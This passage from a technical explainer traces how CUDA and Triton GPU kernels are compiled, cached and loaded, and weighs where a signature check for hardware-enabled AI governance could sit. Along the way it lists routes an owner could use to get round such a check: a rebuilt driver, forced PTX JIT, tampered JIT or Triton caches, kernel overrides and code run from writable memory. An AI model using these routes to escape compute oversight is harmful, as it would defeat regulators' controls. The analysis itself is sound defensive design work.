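# How executable code reaches an NVIDIA GPU at runtime and where a signature check could sit

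## What runs on an NVIDIA GPU and what a signature check must achieve

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that applies the same arithmetic to many pieces of data at once. NVIDIA first built GPUs to draw images, and its data centre models now train and run large AI systems. A GPU sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the CPU, and software on the CPU controls what the GPU computes and when. The CPU, its memory and that software are together called the host. A function compiled to run on the GPU is called a GPU kernel, and is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.

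NVIDIA signs the firmware that starts and manages its GPUs, and the hardware will not run that firmware if the signature check fails. NVIDIA documents no such check for GPU kernels, the programs that customers run on the GPU. A customer can write and run a kernel without anyone's approval. Some people who want chips to enforce rules on AI would like to add a signature check for kernels. Whether such a check would work depends on where in the machine it sits and whom it has to stop.

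### Whose code runs where

When a program adds two long lists of numbers on the GPU, the application runs on the CPU and calls libcuda, NVIDIA's closed-source user-mode driver. This library runs inside the application and prepares most of the GPU's work. The kernel-mode driver, whose source code NVIDIA publishes, runs inside the operating system. It sets up the GPU's memory mappings and the channels, which are the queues programs use to submit work.

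The GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that fetch and execute machine code, perform the additions. Copy engines move the lists between host memory and GPU memory. The GPU also has several small control processors, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes as microcontrollers for secure firmware tasks, initialisation and power management. The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles the largest share of the management. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of its driver manual, the GSP takes over tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU. The driver includes the GSP firmware and uses it by default on Turing and later GPUs.

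NVIDIA has published little else about these processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the processors' roles on the H100, a Hopper-generation data centre GPU, from patents, the open driver code and intercepted messages.

| Part | Where it is | Whose code it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Host | The user's | Decides what to compute |
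| User-mode driver (libcuda) | Host, inside the application | NVIDIA's, closed | Prepares most GPU work |
| Kernel-mode driver | Host, inside the operating system | NVIDIA's, source published | Sets up memory mappings and channels |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | GPU | NVIDIA's signed firmware | Starts the boot chain on Hopper and Blackwell |
| GSP | GPU | NVIDIA's signed firmware | Initialises the GPU and manages its resources |
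| SEC2, a security processor | GPU | NVIDIA's signed firmware | Verifies and decrypts commands and data in confidential computing mode |
| Copy engines | GPU | None; they carry out copy commands | Move data, and encrypt or decrypt it where needed |
| SMs | GPU | GPU kernels, from the user or from libraries | Do the computing |

The third column is fairly reliable, but it is less certain which control processor does which security job. For example, an NVIDIA talk attributes attestation to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents attribute it to SEC2.

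Gu and colleagues found that the GSP exchanges messages only with the kernel-mode driver. The user-mode driver can open its own channels to SEC2 and the copy engines. So although the chip has signed NVIDIA firmware, a user's code doesn't necessarily pass through that firmware on its way to the SMs.

### What a hash, a signature, a MAC and an attestation report prove

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether a file is identical to the one hashed earlier, but not who made it. An attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash will pass the comparison.

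To create digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. For a message *m* with hash H(*m*), the signer computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), and anyone can then check it by running Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*). Success proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not prove that the code is harmless or that the signer still approves of it, since an old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature. It also does not prove that a processor later ran the checked bytes.

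The result is also only as trustworthy as the public key, because someone who can replace that key with their own can sign any code and have it pass the check. NVIDIA's attestation verifier guards against a similar substitution. It receives a certificate chain from the driver and replaces the root certificate with a local copy, in case the driver is compromised.

A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a single shared key *k*. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. HMAC is a common MAC built from a hash function. Since both sides hold the same key, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. A MAC therefore suits two parties who trust each other but not whatever lies between them.

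Confidential computing mode protects code and data from the host by tying an NVIDIA GPU to an encrypted virtual machine. In this mode, the user-mode driver can tag its commands with an HMAC key, and SEC2 verifies the tags before the commands execute. Gu and colleagues call such commands signed, but the tag shows only that the commands arrived unaltered from the virtual machine that holds the key. No third party has approved them, and the virtual machine can tag any command its user wants.

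Attestation is a signed report by a device about its own state. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* defines three roles. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. On the H100, the evidence contains 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret in its fuses, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release of its driver and start-up firmware.

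A successful attestation proves that the GPU is genuine and in a state NVIDIA recognises, but it does not show which GPU kernels ran. The reference values describe NVIDIA's releases, so they include no entry for a kernel that a customer wrote.

### Two adversaries

People use "signed GPU code" for two jobs that have little in common.

Suppose a hospital rents a GPU server and worries that somebody at the cloud company will alter its GPU kernels. The hospital signs its code with a key it chose and wants to know if any byte changes. Confidential computing mode serves roughly this need. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may control the host operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the traffic between CPU and GPU. The aim is to protect the hospital's own virtual machine.

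If a regulator wants the hospital to run only approved GPU kernels, the regulator holds the signing key and the hospital is the adversary. The hospital then controls everything the first arrangement protected, including both halves of the driver and the session keys. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, and that compromising it undermines the whole scheme. The hospital doesn't need to compromise the virtual machine to break the regulator's rule, because it already controls it.

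An owner who also controls the physical host can rebuild the open kernel-mode driver without the check, or insert a modified library between the application and libcuda. The H100 researchers inserted such a library to observe what the closed driver was doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a privileged host can also reset, forge or suppress the GPU's usage counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log.

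They also sort deployments into four cases by which parts an outside observer can trust. The GPU is untrusted in three of them, and in the other the host and the GPU share the vendor's secure channel. The list omits an untrusted host with a trusted GPU, which is the case a check inside the GPU would have to provide.

The purpose of a signature check also determines who wants it to work. A hospital that uses one to protect its own code will notice and complain if the check breaks. But if the check exists to restrain the hospital, nobody on site has a reason to report that it has failed.

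Renting helps a little, because a cloud company that keeps control of the host could police its tenants, which is much easier than policing the cloud company itself. But a rule meant to bind everyone must also work when the operator and tenant are the same firm or cooperate.

### Who wants the harder check

The demand for a signature check comes from hardware-enabled governance, the idea that AI chips themselves should help verify or enforce rules on computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for targeting chips, which is that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of companies. It surveys mechanisms including verified reports about training runs, checks on a chip's location, and chips that work only with a valid licence.

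The most demanding version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, short of destroying the device. This is much stricter than confidential computing, whose threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe inside. The memo also suggests an interlock that would make executable instructions pass through a separate compliance processor before they could load into the main one. A signature check on GPU kernels would be about the simplest rule such an interlock could apply.

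Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) are slightly less absolute in their longer interim report on the same design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Ideally, they write, circumvention would be technically infeasible even with physical access, but a somewhat easier goal is to make it too expensive per device to be worthwhile. They say it is unclear whether a nation-state could defeat the best tamper-responsive enclosures available. The memo's wording is therefore best read as describing the highest level of protection. A weaker check may still stop a company that fears its auditors, though it may fail against a government.

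NVIDIA's actual requirement for customers is different and is meant to catch smuggling. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will make non-US "neoclouds", companies that mostly rent out GPU capacity to AI developers, use a tool named Fleet Intelligence. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* explains that the tool was largely opt-in until then. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs when NVIDIA made the announcement.

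Fleet Intelligence does not inspect programs. An agent on the host sends readings to an NVIDIA cloud service, and NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what it collects. There are serial numbers, driver and firmware versions, IP addresses, temperatures, power draw, memory use and error counts. The closest the list comes to describing a workload is a set of activity ratios, such as the share of cycles in which the GPU's matrix units are busy. No field names a program or carries the hash of a GPU kernel. (A "kernel version" does appear, but it belongs to the operating system.)

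The evidence looks thin even for location, since IP addresses are the only listed fields that bear on it and an owner could presumably reroute network traffic without much trouble. The evidence for identity is stronger, because NVIDIA describes daily or on-demand attestation with measurements that the GPU signs on the device, and an owner would struggle to fake that signature. This attestation is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, not on Hopper. The agent is also read-only, so it cannot stop a GPU kernel from running.

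NVIDIA has not presented any of this as a step towards controlling workloads. When it described the service in December 2025, it said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. That statement would be hard to reconcile with a GPU that rejected its owner's code because a third party had not signed it.

### Five tests for a checkpoint

A designer could put a signature check in the host driver, the GSP firmware, an attested virtual machine or the GPU hardware, and the same five questions apply to each.

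1. Does all code pass it? An owner who is looking for a way around needs only one unchecked route. A check on files that an application loads from disk misses code that the application generates while it runs, unless that code goes through the same door.

2. Is the code in its final form there? Many applications carry PTX, a portable intermediate instruction set, and the driver translates it into SASS, the machine code of a particular GPU generation, shortly before it runs. A signature on the PTX covers bytes that the SMs never execute. Everything then rests on the translator, which normally runs on the host.

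3. Who controls the checker? Whoever can edit the checking code, replace the public key or skip the call decides the outcome, however strong the cryptography is.

4. Can the code change afterwards? The check reads memory at one moment and the SMs fetch instructions from it later. Anyone who can write to that memory in between can substitute other code. Security engineers know this as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

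5. What does it cost? The bill includes delay, chip area, power and the patience of developers whose tools produce new GPU kernels all day. Petrie and colleagues add that a mechanism must not hamper cooling much and that manufacturers should be able to build it at scale within two to four years. They also want protection against an attacker who deletes the keys that authorise updates, since that could affect GPUs in large numbers.

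The importance of each answer depends on the adversary. A hospital that protects its own code wants to control the checker, so a check in its own driver may suit it well. For the regulator, a check that the owner controls fails even if the answers to the other four questions are good. A check at launch leaves less time for tampering than a check at loading, but it adds overhead far more often, because a program usually loads a GPU kernel once and may then launch it millions of times.

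## Compiling and loading ordinary CUDA code

A GPU kernel changes form several times between being written and running on the GPU, and a signature on one form does not carry over to the next. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, includes the CUDA Toolkit and a driver. The toolkit contains the compilers and is normally installed on the developer's machine. The driver is installed on the machine with the GPU and also contains a compiler.

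The function below adds two lists of numbers, which is enough to show the whole path. It runs in many GPU threads at once. Each thread works out its position in the lists and adds one pair of numbers.

```
__global__ void vadd(const float *x, const float *y, float *sum, int count)
{
    int k = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (k < count)
        sum[k] = x[k] + y[k];
}
```

The word `__global__` marks the function as a GPU kernel. The rest of the source file is ordinary C++ for the CPU, which reserves GPU memory, copies the lists there and launches the kernel. Finn's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* follows an equivalent program that adds about a million pairs on an RTX 4090, a consumer card from NVIDIA's Ada generation.

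### From source code to machine code

The developer types one command, `nvcc`, which runs several other programs in turn:

1. `nvcc` separates the GPU functions from the host code and passes the host code to an ordinary C++ compiler, which is gcc by default on Linux.
2. `cicc`, a compiler built on the open-source LLVM framework, translates the GPU functions into PTX.
3. `ptxas` translates the PTX into SASS for one GPU architecture and writes it to a cubin.
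4. `fatbinary` bundles the cubin and the PTX into one container. `nvcc` embeds this container in the host program, and a linker produces the finished executable.

With the option `--keep`, `nvcc` leaves all the intermediate files on disk, so a developer can inspect, hash or sign any of them. Three excerpts from Finn's listings show how PTX relates to SASS:

| PTX | SASS for the RTX 4090 | Purpose |
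|---|---|---|
| `mad.lo.s32 %r1, %r3, %r4, %r5` | `IMAD R6, R6, c[0x0][0x0], R3` | Compute this thread's position in the lists |
| `mul.wide.s32 %rd5, %r1, 4` and then `add.s64 %rd6, %rd4, %rd5` | `IMAD.WIDE R2, R6, R7, c[0x0][0x160]` | Find the address of this thread's number in the first list |
| `add.f32 %f3, %f2, %f1` | `FADD R9, R4, R3` | Add the two numbers |

PTX is plain text for a virtual GPU with as many registers as the program needs. The SASS uses physical registers, and `ptxas` has fitted about ten virtual registers into seven of them. It has also fused the multiplication and addition in the second row into one instruction. The operand `c[0x0][0x160]` is a slot in constant memory where the driver puts the address of the first list at launch. The lists and their length are therefore not part of the machine code, so a signature on the code does not cover them.

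`ptxas` also sets the timing of instructions. Every SASS instruction is 128 bits long, and Finn explains that some of these bits specify how many cycles the SM waits before the thread group's next instruction. For arithmetic, the SM relies on this number and doesn't check whether a result is ready. Someone who changed only the wait could presumably make the program read a register too early and compute the wrong answer. NVIDIA's disassembler hides the timing bits by default, so a reviewer who reads the usual listing wouldn't see this change, but a signature over the raw bytes covers those bits.

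The same PTX can be compiled into different SASS for different GPUs. NVIDIA gives virtual architectures names such as `compute_80` and real ones names such as `sm_80`, where the last digit is the minor version and the digits before it are the major version. Instruction sets and encodings differ between major versions. According to NVIDIA's compiler manual, for example, an application compiled for version 9.0 (Hopper) will not run on a 10.0 (Blackwell) GPU, or vice versa. Compiled code is more portable within a major version. For example, code for `sm_80` also runs on the RTX 4090, which is `sm_89`.

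NVIDIA chose to change its machine code freely between GPU generations and rely on PTX to keep old programs working. It could instead have kept one binary format across generations, as CPU makers do.

### What the executable contains

A cubin is a file in the ELF format, which Linux also uses for ordinary executables. In the example's cubin, Finn finds a symbol table, some CUDA-specific sections and a section named `.text.vadd`, which contains the machine code.

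A fatbinary can hold several cubins and several pieces of PTX, all made from the same source. The developer chooses the contents with compiler flags, which the *NVCC* chapter of NVIDIA's programming guide describes. `-arch=sm_80` produces a cubin and PTX, while `-arch=compute_80` produces only PTX. `-arch=native` produces a cubin for the developer's own GPU and no PTX, and `-arch=all` produces cubins for every supported architecture plus the newest PTX.

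By default, `nvcc` targets the oldest architecture the toolkit supports, which is `sm_75` (Turing) in the current toolkit. A program built this way contains no machine code that a Hopper or Blackwell GPU can run, so the driver has to translate the PTX. A signature scheme that covers only cubins would therefore fail on programs built with the default settings.

Anyone can also make a fatbinary outside the normal build. CUDA 12.4 introduced nvFatbin, a library that lets an application assemble one in memory at runtime. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the library, it does not depend on the driver and works on a computer without a GPU. It produces the same type of file as the offline tool, so the container format does not show where the code came from.

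### How the driver chooses and translates the code

`nvcc` adds a hidden function to the executable that runs before `main`. It registers the embedded fatbinary with the CUDA runtime, a library that `nvcc` normally links into the application, and records which GPU kernel belongs to which host function. Nothing has reached the GPU yet. At the first GPU call, the runtime opens libcuda, the user-mode driver. It comes with the GPU's driver, not the toolkit, so the developer usually can't choose its version.

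libcuda then has to pick something from the fatbinary that the GPU can run. A reply in *Disabling driver code cache and minimize disk activity?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives the order. The driver looks for SASS that matches the GPU. If it finds none, it looks for suitable PTX and translates that, and if there is no suitable PTX either, it returns an error.

The user can override this choice by setting the environment variable `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT`. The driver then ignores the application's cubins and compiles the PTX instead, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables*. This can produce machine code that the signer has never seen, even if the fatbinary has a valid signature and a usable cubin.

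Translating code while the program runs is called JIT compilation, and it delays the start of the application. The driver therefore caches the results on disk and reuses them in later runs. On Linux, the cache is in `~/.nv/ComputeCache` by default. The default size limit is 1 GiB on servers and desktops, and the driver evicts older entries when the cache is full. Users can move the cache with `CUDA_CACHE_PATH` or turn it off with `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE`.

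A signature check on the PTX does not cover the translations in this cache. If the driver finds a translation there, the GPU runs code from a file that the checker did not verify and that the user can normally edit.

Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on how the driver validates cache entries, which NVIDIA does not seem to document. In another forum thread, *Persisting CUDA cache between boots*, a developer of an unattended system asked whether the driver would reject a corrupted entry, for example by checking a checksum. The person who replied had no details and suggested turning the cache off. A checksum would catch only accidental corruption, since an attacker could replace it along with the entry. A designer who wants to check PTX should disable the cache or verify its contents separately.

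### Linking, lazy loading and the copy to the GPU

The example fits in one source file, but a larger program may spread its GPU functions over several. The developer can then compile each file into relocatable code, which is machine code with some addresses not yet filled in. NVIDIA's linker joins the compiled files when the developer builds the program.

An application can also do this joining at run time. NVIDIA's *Module Management*, a chapter of the driver's programming reference, describes the calls. The application starts with `cuLinkCreate` and adds pieces from files or memory with `cuLinkAddFile` and `cuLinkAddData`. `cuLinkComplete` then returns a finished cubin in the application's memory, and the application passes it to an ordinary loading call. Even if every piece were signed, the combined cubin would be new and unsigned, and the application could alter it before loading it.

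When a program loads CUDA code, the driver by default waits to put each kernel on the GPU until the program needs it. This is called lazy loading, and it saves time and memory when a program uses only a few of the many kernels in a large library. NVIDIA introduced it as an option in CUDA 11.7. According to NVIDIA's *Lazy Loading*, it became the default on Linux with CUDA 12.2 and on Windows with 12.3. One exception, according to an earlier edition of the same chapter, is kernels whose addresses the program stores in global variables, which the driver loads at once.

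Lazy loading widens the gap between a signature check and the use of the checked code. A check in the loading call may examine a whole library at program start, and the driver may copy one of its kernels to the GPU an hour later. Until then, the kernel is data in host memory. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who patches a kernel there, or on disk before loading, without leaving a trace in the CPU's flow of execution. Checking each kernel when the driver copies it would close most of this gap. It would also require less work, because the check could skip kernels that the program never uses.

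When the program launches `vadd` for the first time, the driver reserves a buffer in GPU memory and copies the SASS into it. Later launches reuse that copy. To launch `vadd`, the driver must still give the GPU the code's address and signal that there is work to do.

### What the loading calls check

The runtime loads embedded code automatically, but an application can also load code itself. The driver has an older set of calls for "modules" and a newer set, introduced in CUDA 12.0, for "libraries". A module belongs to one context, which is the driver's state for one program on one GPU, while a library can be used in several contexts.

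| Driver call | Where the code comes from | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `cuModuleLoad` | File | Cubin, PTX, fatbinary or Tile IR |
| `cuModuleLoadData`, `cuModuleLoadDataEx` | Memory | Cubin, PTX or fatbinary |
| `cuModuleLoadFatBinary` | Memory | Fatbinary |
| `cuLibraryLoadFromFile` | File | Cubin, PTX, fatbinary or Tile IR |
| `cuLibraryLoadData` | Memory | Cubin, PTX, fatbinary or Tile IR |
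| `cuLinkAddFile`, `cuLinkAddData` | File or memory | PTX and other pieces for linking |

Since CUDA 12.8, the runtime has included its own versions of the driver's library calls, `cudaLibraryLoadFromFile` and `cudaLibraryLoadData`. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Loading in the CUDA Runtime* presents them as a way to load code that an application has just compiled. A checker that hooks only the module calls, or only the calls that take a file name, would miss a lot of code.

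The documented errors for the loading calls roughly indicate what the driver validates. NVIDIA's *Library Management* lists errors for invalid PTX, an unsupported PTX version, no code for the GPU, a missing symbol, and insufficient memory. It also lists an error for when the driver cannot find the JIT compiler, which suggests that the compiler is a separate component that someone could replace. No error concerns a signature, and no argument takes a signature or a public key. The API has a general "not permitted" error, but NVIDIA lists it for other operations and not for loading. The calls accept handwritten PTX as readily as PTX from `nvcc`.

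Missing documentation is, on its own, weak evidence that the driver has no signature check, because a closed driver could contain undocumented ones. But five of *WarpGuard*'s six authors work at NVIDIA, and Lindenmeier and colleagues state that the GPU runtime does not verify that the kernel image it dispatches is the intended one. They treat this as a weakness that other software has to make up for. It would be surprising if the driver had a general signature check they did not know about.

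A check added to these calls must determine where the code ends, because `cuLibraryLoadData` receives a pointer to the start of the code but no length. PTX ends at a zero byte, and for a cubin or fatbinary the driver presumably reads the length from the headers. The checker must find the same end as the driver, even in a malformed file, or the driver might use bytes that the checker never hashed. The safest arrangement is to parse the file once, copy the result to memory that the application cannot write to, and give that copy to both the checker and the loader.

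### CUDA Tile IR

With CUDA 13.1, NVIDIA introduced Tile IR, a second portable format alongside PTX. A Tile IR program describes operations on tiles, which are blocks of an array, and the compiler distributes the work over threads. Tile IR is delivered as compact bytecode, unlike PTX, which is text.

A developer can compile CUDA Tile IR bytecode into a cubin in advance with the toolkit program `tileiras`, then load it like any other cubin. Alternatively, the application can pass the bytecode itself to `cuModuleLoad`, and the driver compiles it for the GPU in the machine. NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR*, the project's public code repository, contains an example that works both ways with the same launch call. The bytecode can also be stored in a fatbinary, as PTX can, according to the slides of *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026).

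The *Stability* chapter of NVIDIA's Tile IR manual lists support for Blackwell GPUs from version 13.1, Ampere and Ada from 13.2, and Hopper from 13.3. The coming Rubin generation has preview support in 13.4. A single bytecode file can run on all of these GPUs.

Signing only the usual build outputs can leave Tile IR code unsigned. A source file can contain both tile functions and ordinary GPU kernels. According to NVIDIA's compiler manual, when a developer uses the usual `nvcc` options to produce PTX, a cubin or a fatbinary from such a file, the result leaves out the tile code. The developer has to request that code with separate options such as `--tilecubin` and `--tilefatbin`. A checker should also reject any format it does not recognise, since one written for the three formats of CUDA 12.4 would have no rule for Tile IR.

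NVIDIA is more explicit about translation here than in most of its PTX documentation, warning that a different version of the toolchain "may produce a different program" from the same bytecode. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) for Tile IR 13.4, dated 26 October, report that both `tileiras` and the driver's JIT compiler now apply the same series of optimisations, such as removing repeated calculations and moving constant work out of loops. An operator who installs the new driver may therefore get different machine code from an unchanged bytecode file.

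NVIDIA promises that compilation is deterministic for a fixed toolchain, configuration and GPU target. This promise appears in a passage about program behaviour, so it may not extend to the exact bytes of the output. If it does, an inspector could recompile signed bytecode with the same versions and compare the results, but they should test this before building a scheme on it.

### What a signature covers at each stage

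A signer can sign any of five forms of the same program. The further the signed form is from source code and the closer it is to the GPU, the more the signature covers of what runs, but the more often it becomes invalid.

| Signed form | What the signature covers | What it leaves open | What makes it invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The programmer's text | Compiler, flags, included files and all machine code | Any edit, even to a comment |
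| PTX (or Tile IR) | Portable instructions | The driver's translation and its options | Recompiling the source with changed results |
| Cubin | SASS and metadata for one architecture | Changes after the check | A new GPU target, a new compiler version or linking |
| Fatbinary | Every version in the container | Which version the driver picks, and its translation of any PTX | Adding a version or changing the compression |
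| Loaded image | The bytes in GPU memory when the checker reads them | Later changes, and code elsewhere in memory | Reloading, if the driver adjusts the code for its location |

A signature on source code is the easiest kind for a reviewer to understand, because they can read what they approve. But it is little evidence of what the executable contains. Macros on the command line can switch parts of the source on or off, and environment variables can add compiler flags without any change to the build script. NVIDIA now has an experimental option that takes an "advanced controls file", which overrides how the compiler treats a particular workload. The signer would have to hold all of these and every included file constant, then have someone repeat the build and compare the results. Even without tampering, the results can differ, because `nvcc` embeds the names of temporary files in its object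 files unless the developer tells it where to put them.

Signing PTX removes the need to trust the first compiler, but the driver's compiler must still be trusted. The application can pass options to that compiler in the same call that loads the PTX, so the signer would have to approve those options too.

The cubin is the first form in which the signature covers machine code. Signing the whole file is safer than signing only the section with the instructions, because the cubin also holds metadata, such as the number of registers each thread needs. An attacker who could change that metadata freely could probably break the program or alter its behaviour. The drawback is that some harmless changes require a new signature. For example, adding line numbers for a profiling tool changes the file, although NVIDIA says that this does not affect execution performance.

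The number of signatures is manageable because the current compiler lists 23 real targets, counting variants, and most organisations use only a few of them. But a cubin compiled today will not run on the next major GPU generation, so the signer has to remain available for as long as customers buy new GPUs.

One signature on a fatbinary saves effort by covering all the versions in it, but the signer should know exactly what those are. If they include PTX, the user can make the driver compile it into unsigned machine code. A smaller problem is that `nvcc` compresses fatbinaries by default and offers several compression modes, so two fatbinaries can hold identical code but have different hashes. Signing each cubin after decompression avoids this, provided the loader uses the same decompressed bytes that the checker verified.

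The loaded image is closest to what the SMs execute. Lindenmeier and colleagues cite SAGE, an existing system that measures a kernel inside the GPU before it runs, so a check at this point is feasible in principle. Comparing the measurement with a signed cubin may be difficult because loading can change the code. Loaders of ELF files often fill in addresses when they place code in memory, and NVIDIA does not document which bytes libcuda changes, if any. Debugging and profiling tools may also insert instructions. A designer would need to compare the cubin with the loaded bytes on real systems and repeat the comparison for new drivers.

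A correct hash of the loaded code also doesn't prove that the GPU runs nothing else. NVIDIA's GPU memory has no permission bit that separates code from data, according to the same authors, so the SMs can execute instructions from an ordinary writable buffer. Code copied into that buffer as data doesn't need a loading call.

### One signed PTX file, four possible results

Suppose a developer compiles `vadd` to PTX for `compute_80` with CUDA 13.0 and signs the resulting file *P*, producing the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*P*)). One customer runs it on an H100 (Hopper, `sm_90`) and another on a B200 (Blackwell, `sm_100`). Neither GPU can run `sm_80` machine code, and the developer shipped none, so the driver compiles the PTX on both. Each customer starts with driver branch R590 and later upgrades to R615.

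The machine code depends on the PTX, the GPU target *g* and the driver version *d*. With the compiler options held fixed, it is *M*(*g*, *d*) = JIT(*P*, *g*, *d*), which gives four cases:

| GPU | Driver R590 | Driver R615 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | *M*(90, 590) | *M*(90, 615) |
| B200 | *M*(100, 590) | *M*(100, 615) |

Verify(*pk*, H(*P*), *s*) succeeds in all four cases because *P* is the same file each time, but none of the four compiled results has the signed hash H(*P*). The H100 and B200 results must differ because the two generations encode instructions differently. For the same GPU, the two drivers might well produce the same code for a function this small, but that seems less likely for a large matrix multiplication.

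The signer cannot easily avoid this variety by choosing the customer's driver. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* lists five driver branches for the CUDA 13 releases so far, and an existing CUDA 13 application can run on any of them. NVIDIA has also stopped bundling the driver with the toolkit, on Windows from CUDA 13.1 and on Linux from 13.4. Approving the machine code itself for six GPU targets and five driver branches could require 30 hashes for this one function, and updates within a branch might add more.

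If the developer ships only cubins and no PTX, the driver has nothing to translate and the signature covers the instructions. But the program won't work on the next major GPU generation until the developer builds and signs another cubin. If portability matters more, the check has to come after the JIT compiler, and someone has to vouch for its output.

A hospital that only wants to protect its own code can sign the PTX and trust the compiler in its own driver. A regulator can't rely on that signature, because the hospital could leave the signed PTX unchanged, replace the compiler, and run whatever the new compiler produces.

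## Code generated while the program runs: Triton and torch.compile

The developer of `vadd` had a PTX file to sign, but many machine-learning programs reach the GPU server as Python text, and a compiler there creates their GPU kernels after the first data arrive.

Programs generate GPU code while they run because it can make them faster. PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for machine learning, normally runs each operation with a GPU kernel compiled in advance. Two operations in a row then need two launches, and the first must write its result to GPU memory for the second to read. A compiler that has both operations can fuse them into one kernel and avoid that write and read. Nobody could prepare a fused kernel for every sequence of operations a researcher might write, and the fastest version also depends on the size of the data and the model of GPU. *Introduction to torch.compile and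 How It Works with vLLM*, by Govedič, Zou and colleagues, reports that PyTorch's own compiler, `torch.compile`, makes programs 1.8 to 2 times faster on average across more than 80 benchmark models.

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving large language models, uses `torch.compile` by default, so a signature scheme has to handle generated code to work on ordinary AI servers. vLLM does have an option, `--enforce-eager`, that turns the compiler off. But this costs speed, and GPU kernels that people wrote by hand in Triton, the language described below, would still compile when the program first uses them.

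### From Python to Triton code

PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) names three components that do the work:

1. TorchDynamo hooks into the Python interpreter and follows one run of the function with real inputs. It records the operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) as a graph.
2. AOTAutograd adds the operations that training needs to compute gradients.
3. TorchInductor optimises the graph and generates code. On NVIDIA GPUs, it mostly writes Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels.

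The graph describes only the path that the function took on that run. *TRIDENT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a normalisation function that calls one of two GPU kernels, depending on the size of its inputs. If the first call has a small weight tensor, TorchDynamo records the branch for small tensors along with a condition, `weight.numel() <= 4096`, which PyTorch calls a guard. On later calls, PyTorch reuses the compiled code if all the guards hold. Otherwise it captures and compiles a new version, so the code that exists depends partly on the input data.

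TorchInductor also fuses operations, tries different block sizes, and can assign a matrix multiplication to Triton or to NVIDIA's cuBLAS or CUTLASS library. It outputs a Python program that reserves memory and launches one or more Triton kernels. A reviewer who approved the original Python function has not seen this generated code.

### From Triton code to the driver

Developers can also write Triton directly. In Triton, the vector addition looks like this:

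```
@triton.jit
def vadd(x, y, out, count, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    k = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    ok = k < count
    total = tl.load(x + k, mask=ok) + tl.load(y + k, mask=ok)
    tl.store(out + k, total, mask=ok)
```

As in Tile IR, the code describes operations on whole blocks of data. The marker `tl.constexpr` makes `BLOCK` a constant that Triton fixes when it compiles the code, while `count` remains an ordinary argument.

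The first call starts the compiler. It keeps the result of every stage in a cache on disk, which Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) describes file by file:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `vadd.ttir` | Triton's own intermediate form, with operations on blocks |
| `vadd.ttgir` | The same operations, arranged for a GPU |
| `vadd.llir` | The form used by LLVM |
| `vadd.ptx` | PTX |
| `vadd.cubin` | SASS for one GPU architecture |
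| `vadd.json` | Metadata about the compilation |

Triton runs `ptxas` itself and passes the resulting machine code, a cubin, to an ordinary loading call such as `cuModuleLoadData`, so the driver has nothing to translate. A checker at that call receives the same kind of file that a developer could have shipped with the application.

Triton names each GPU kernel's cache directory with a SHA-256 hash of the compiler's inputs: Triton's own version and core files, the source function, the GPU type, the options and certain environment variables. The hash does not cover the cubin, so if someone replaces the cubin, the directory name stays correct and Triton will load the replacement. A user can also set `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE`, which makes Triton skip the cache lookup and take PTX or another intermediate form from a directory the user chooses.

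A check built into Triton would miss code from other compilers that may run on the server. NVRTC, NVIDIA's runtime compiler library, accepts CUDA C++ source as a string in memory, so the source never has to exist as a file. It returns PTX or a cubin, which the application then loads. Other libraries run the full CUDA compiler during execution. A user's log in *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, shows FlashInfer, a library that vLLM can use, failing to compile a CUDA source file because the machine lacked a header. According to the reply, vLLM has no documented way to avoid such compilation.

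### How one function becomes hundreds of binaries

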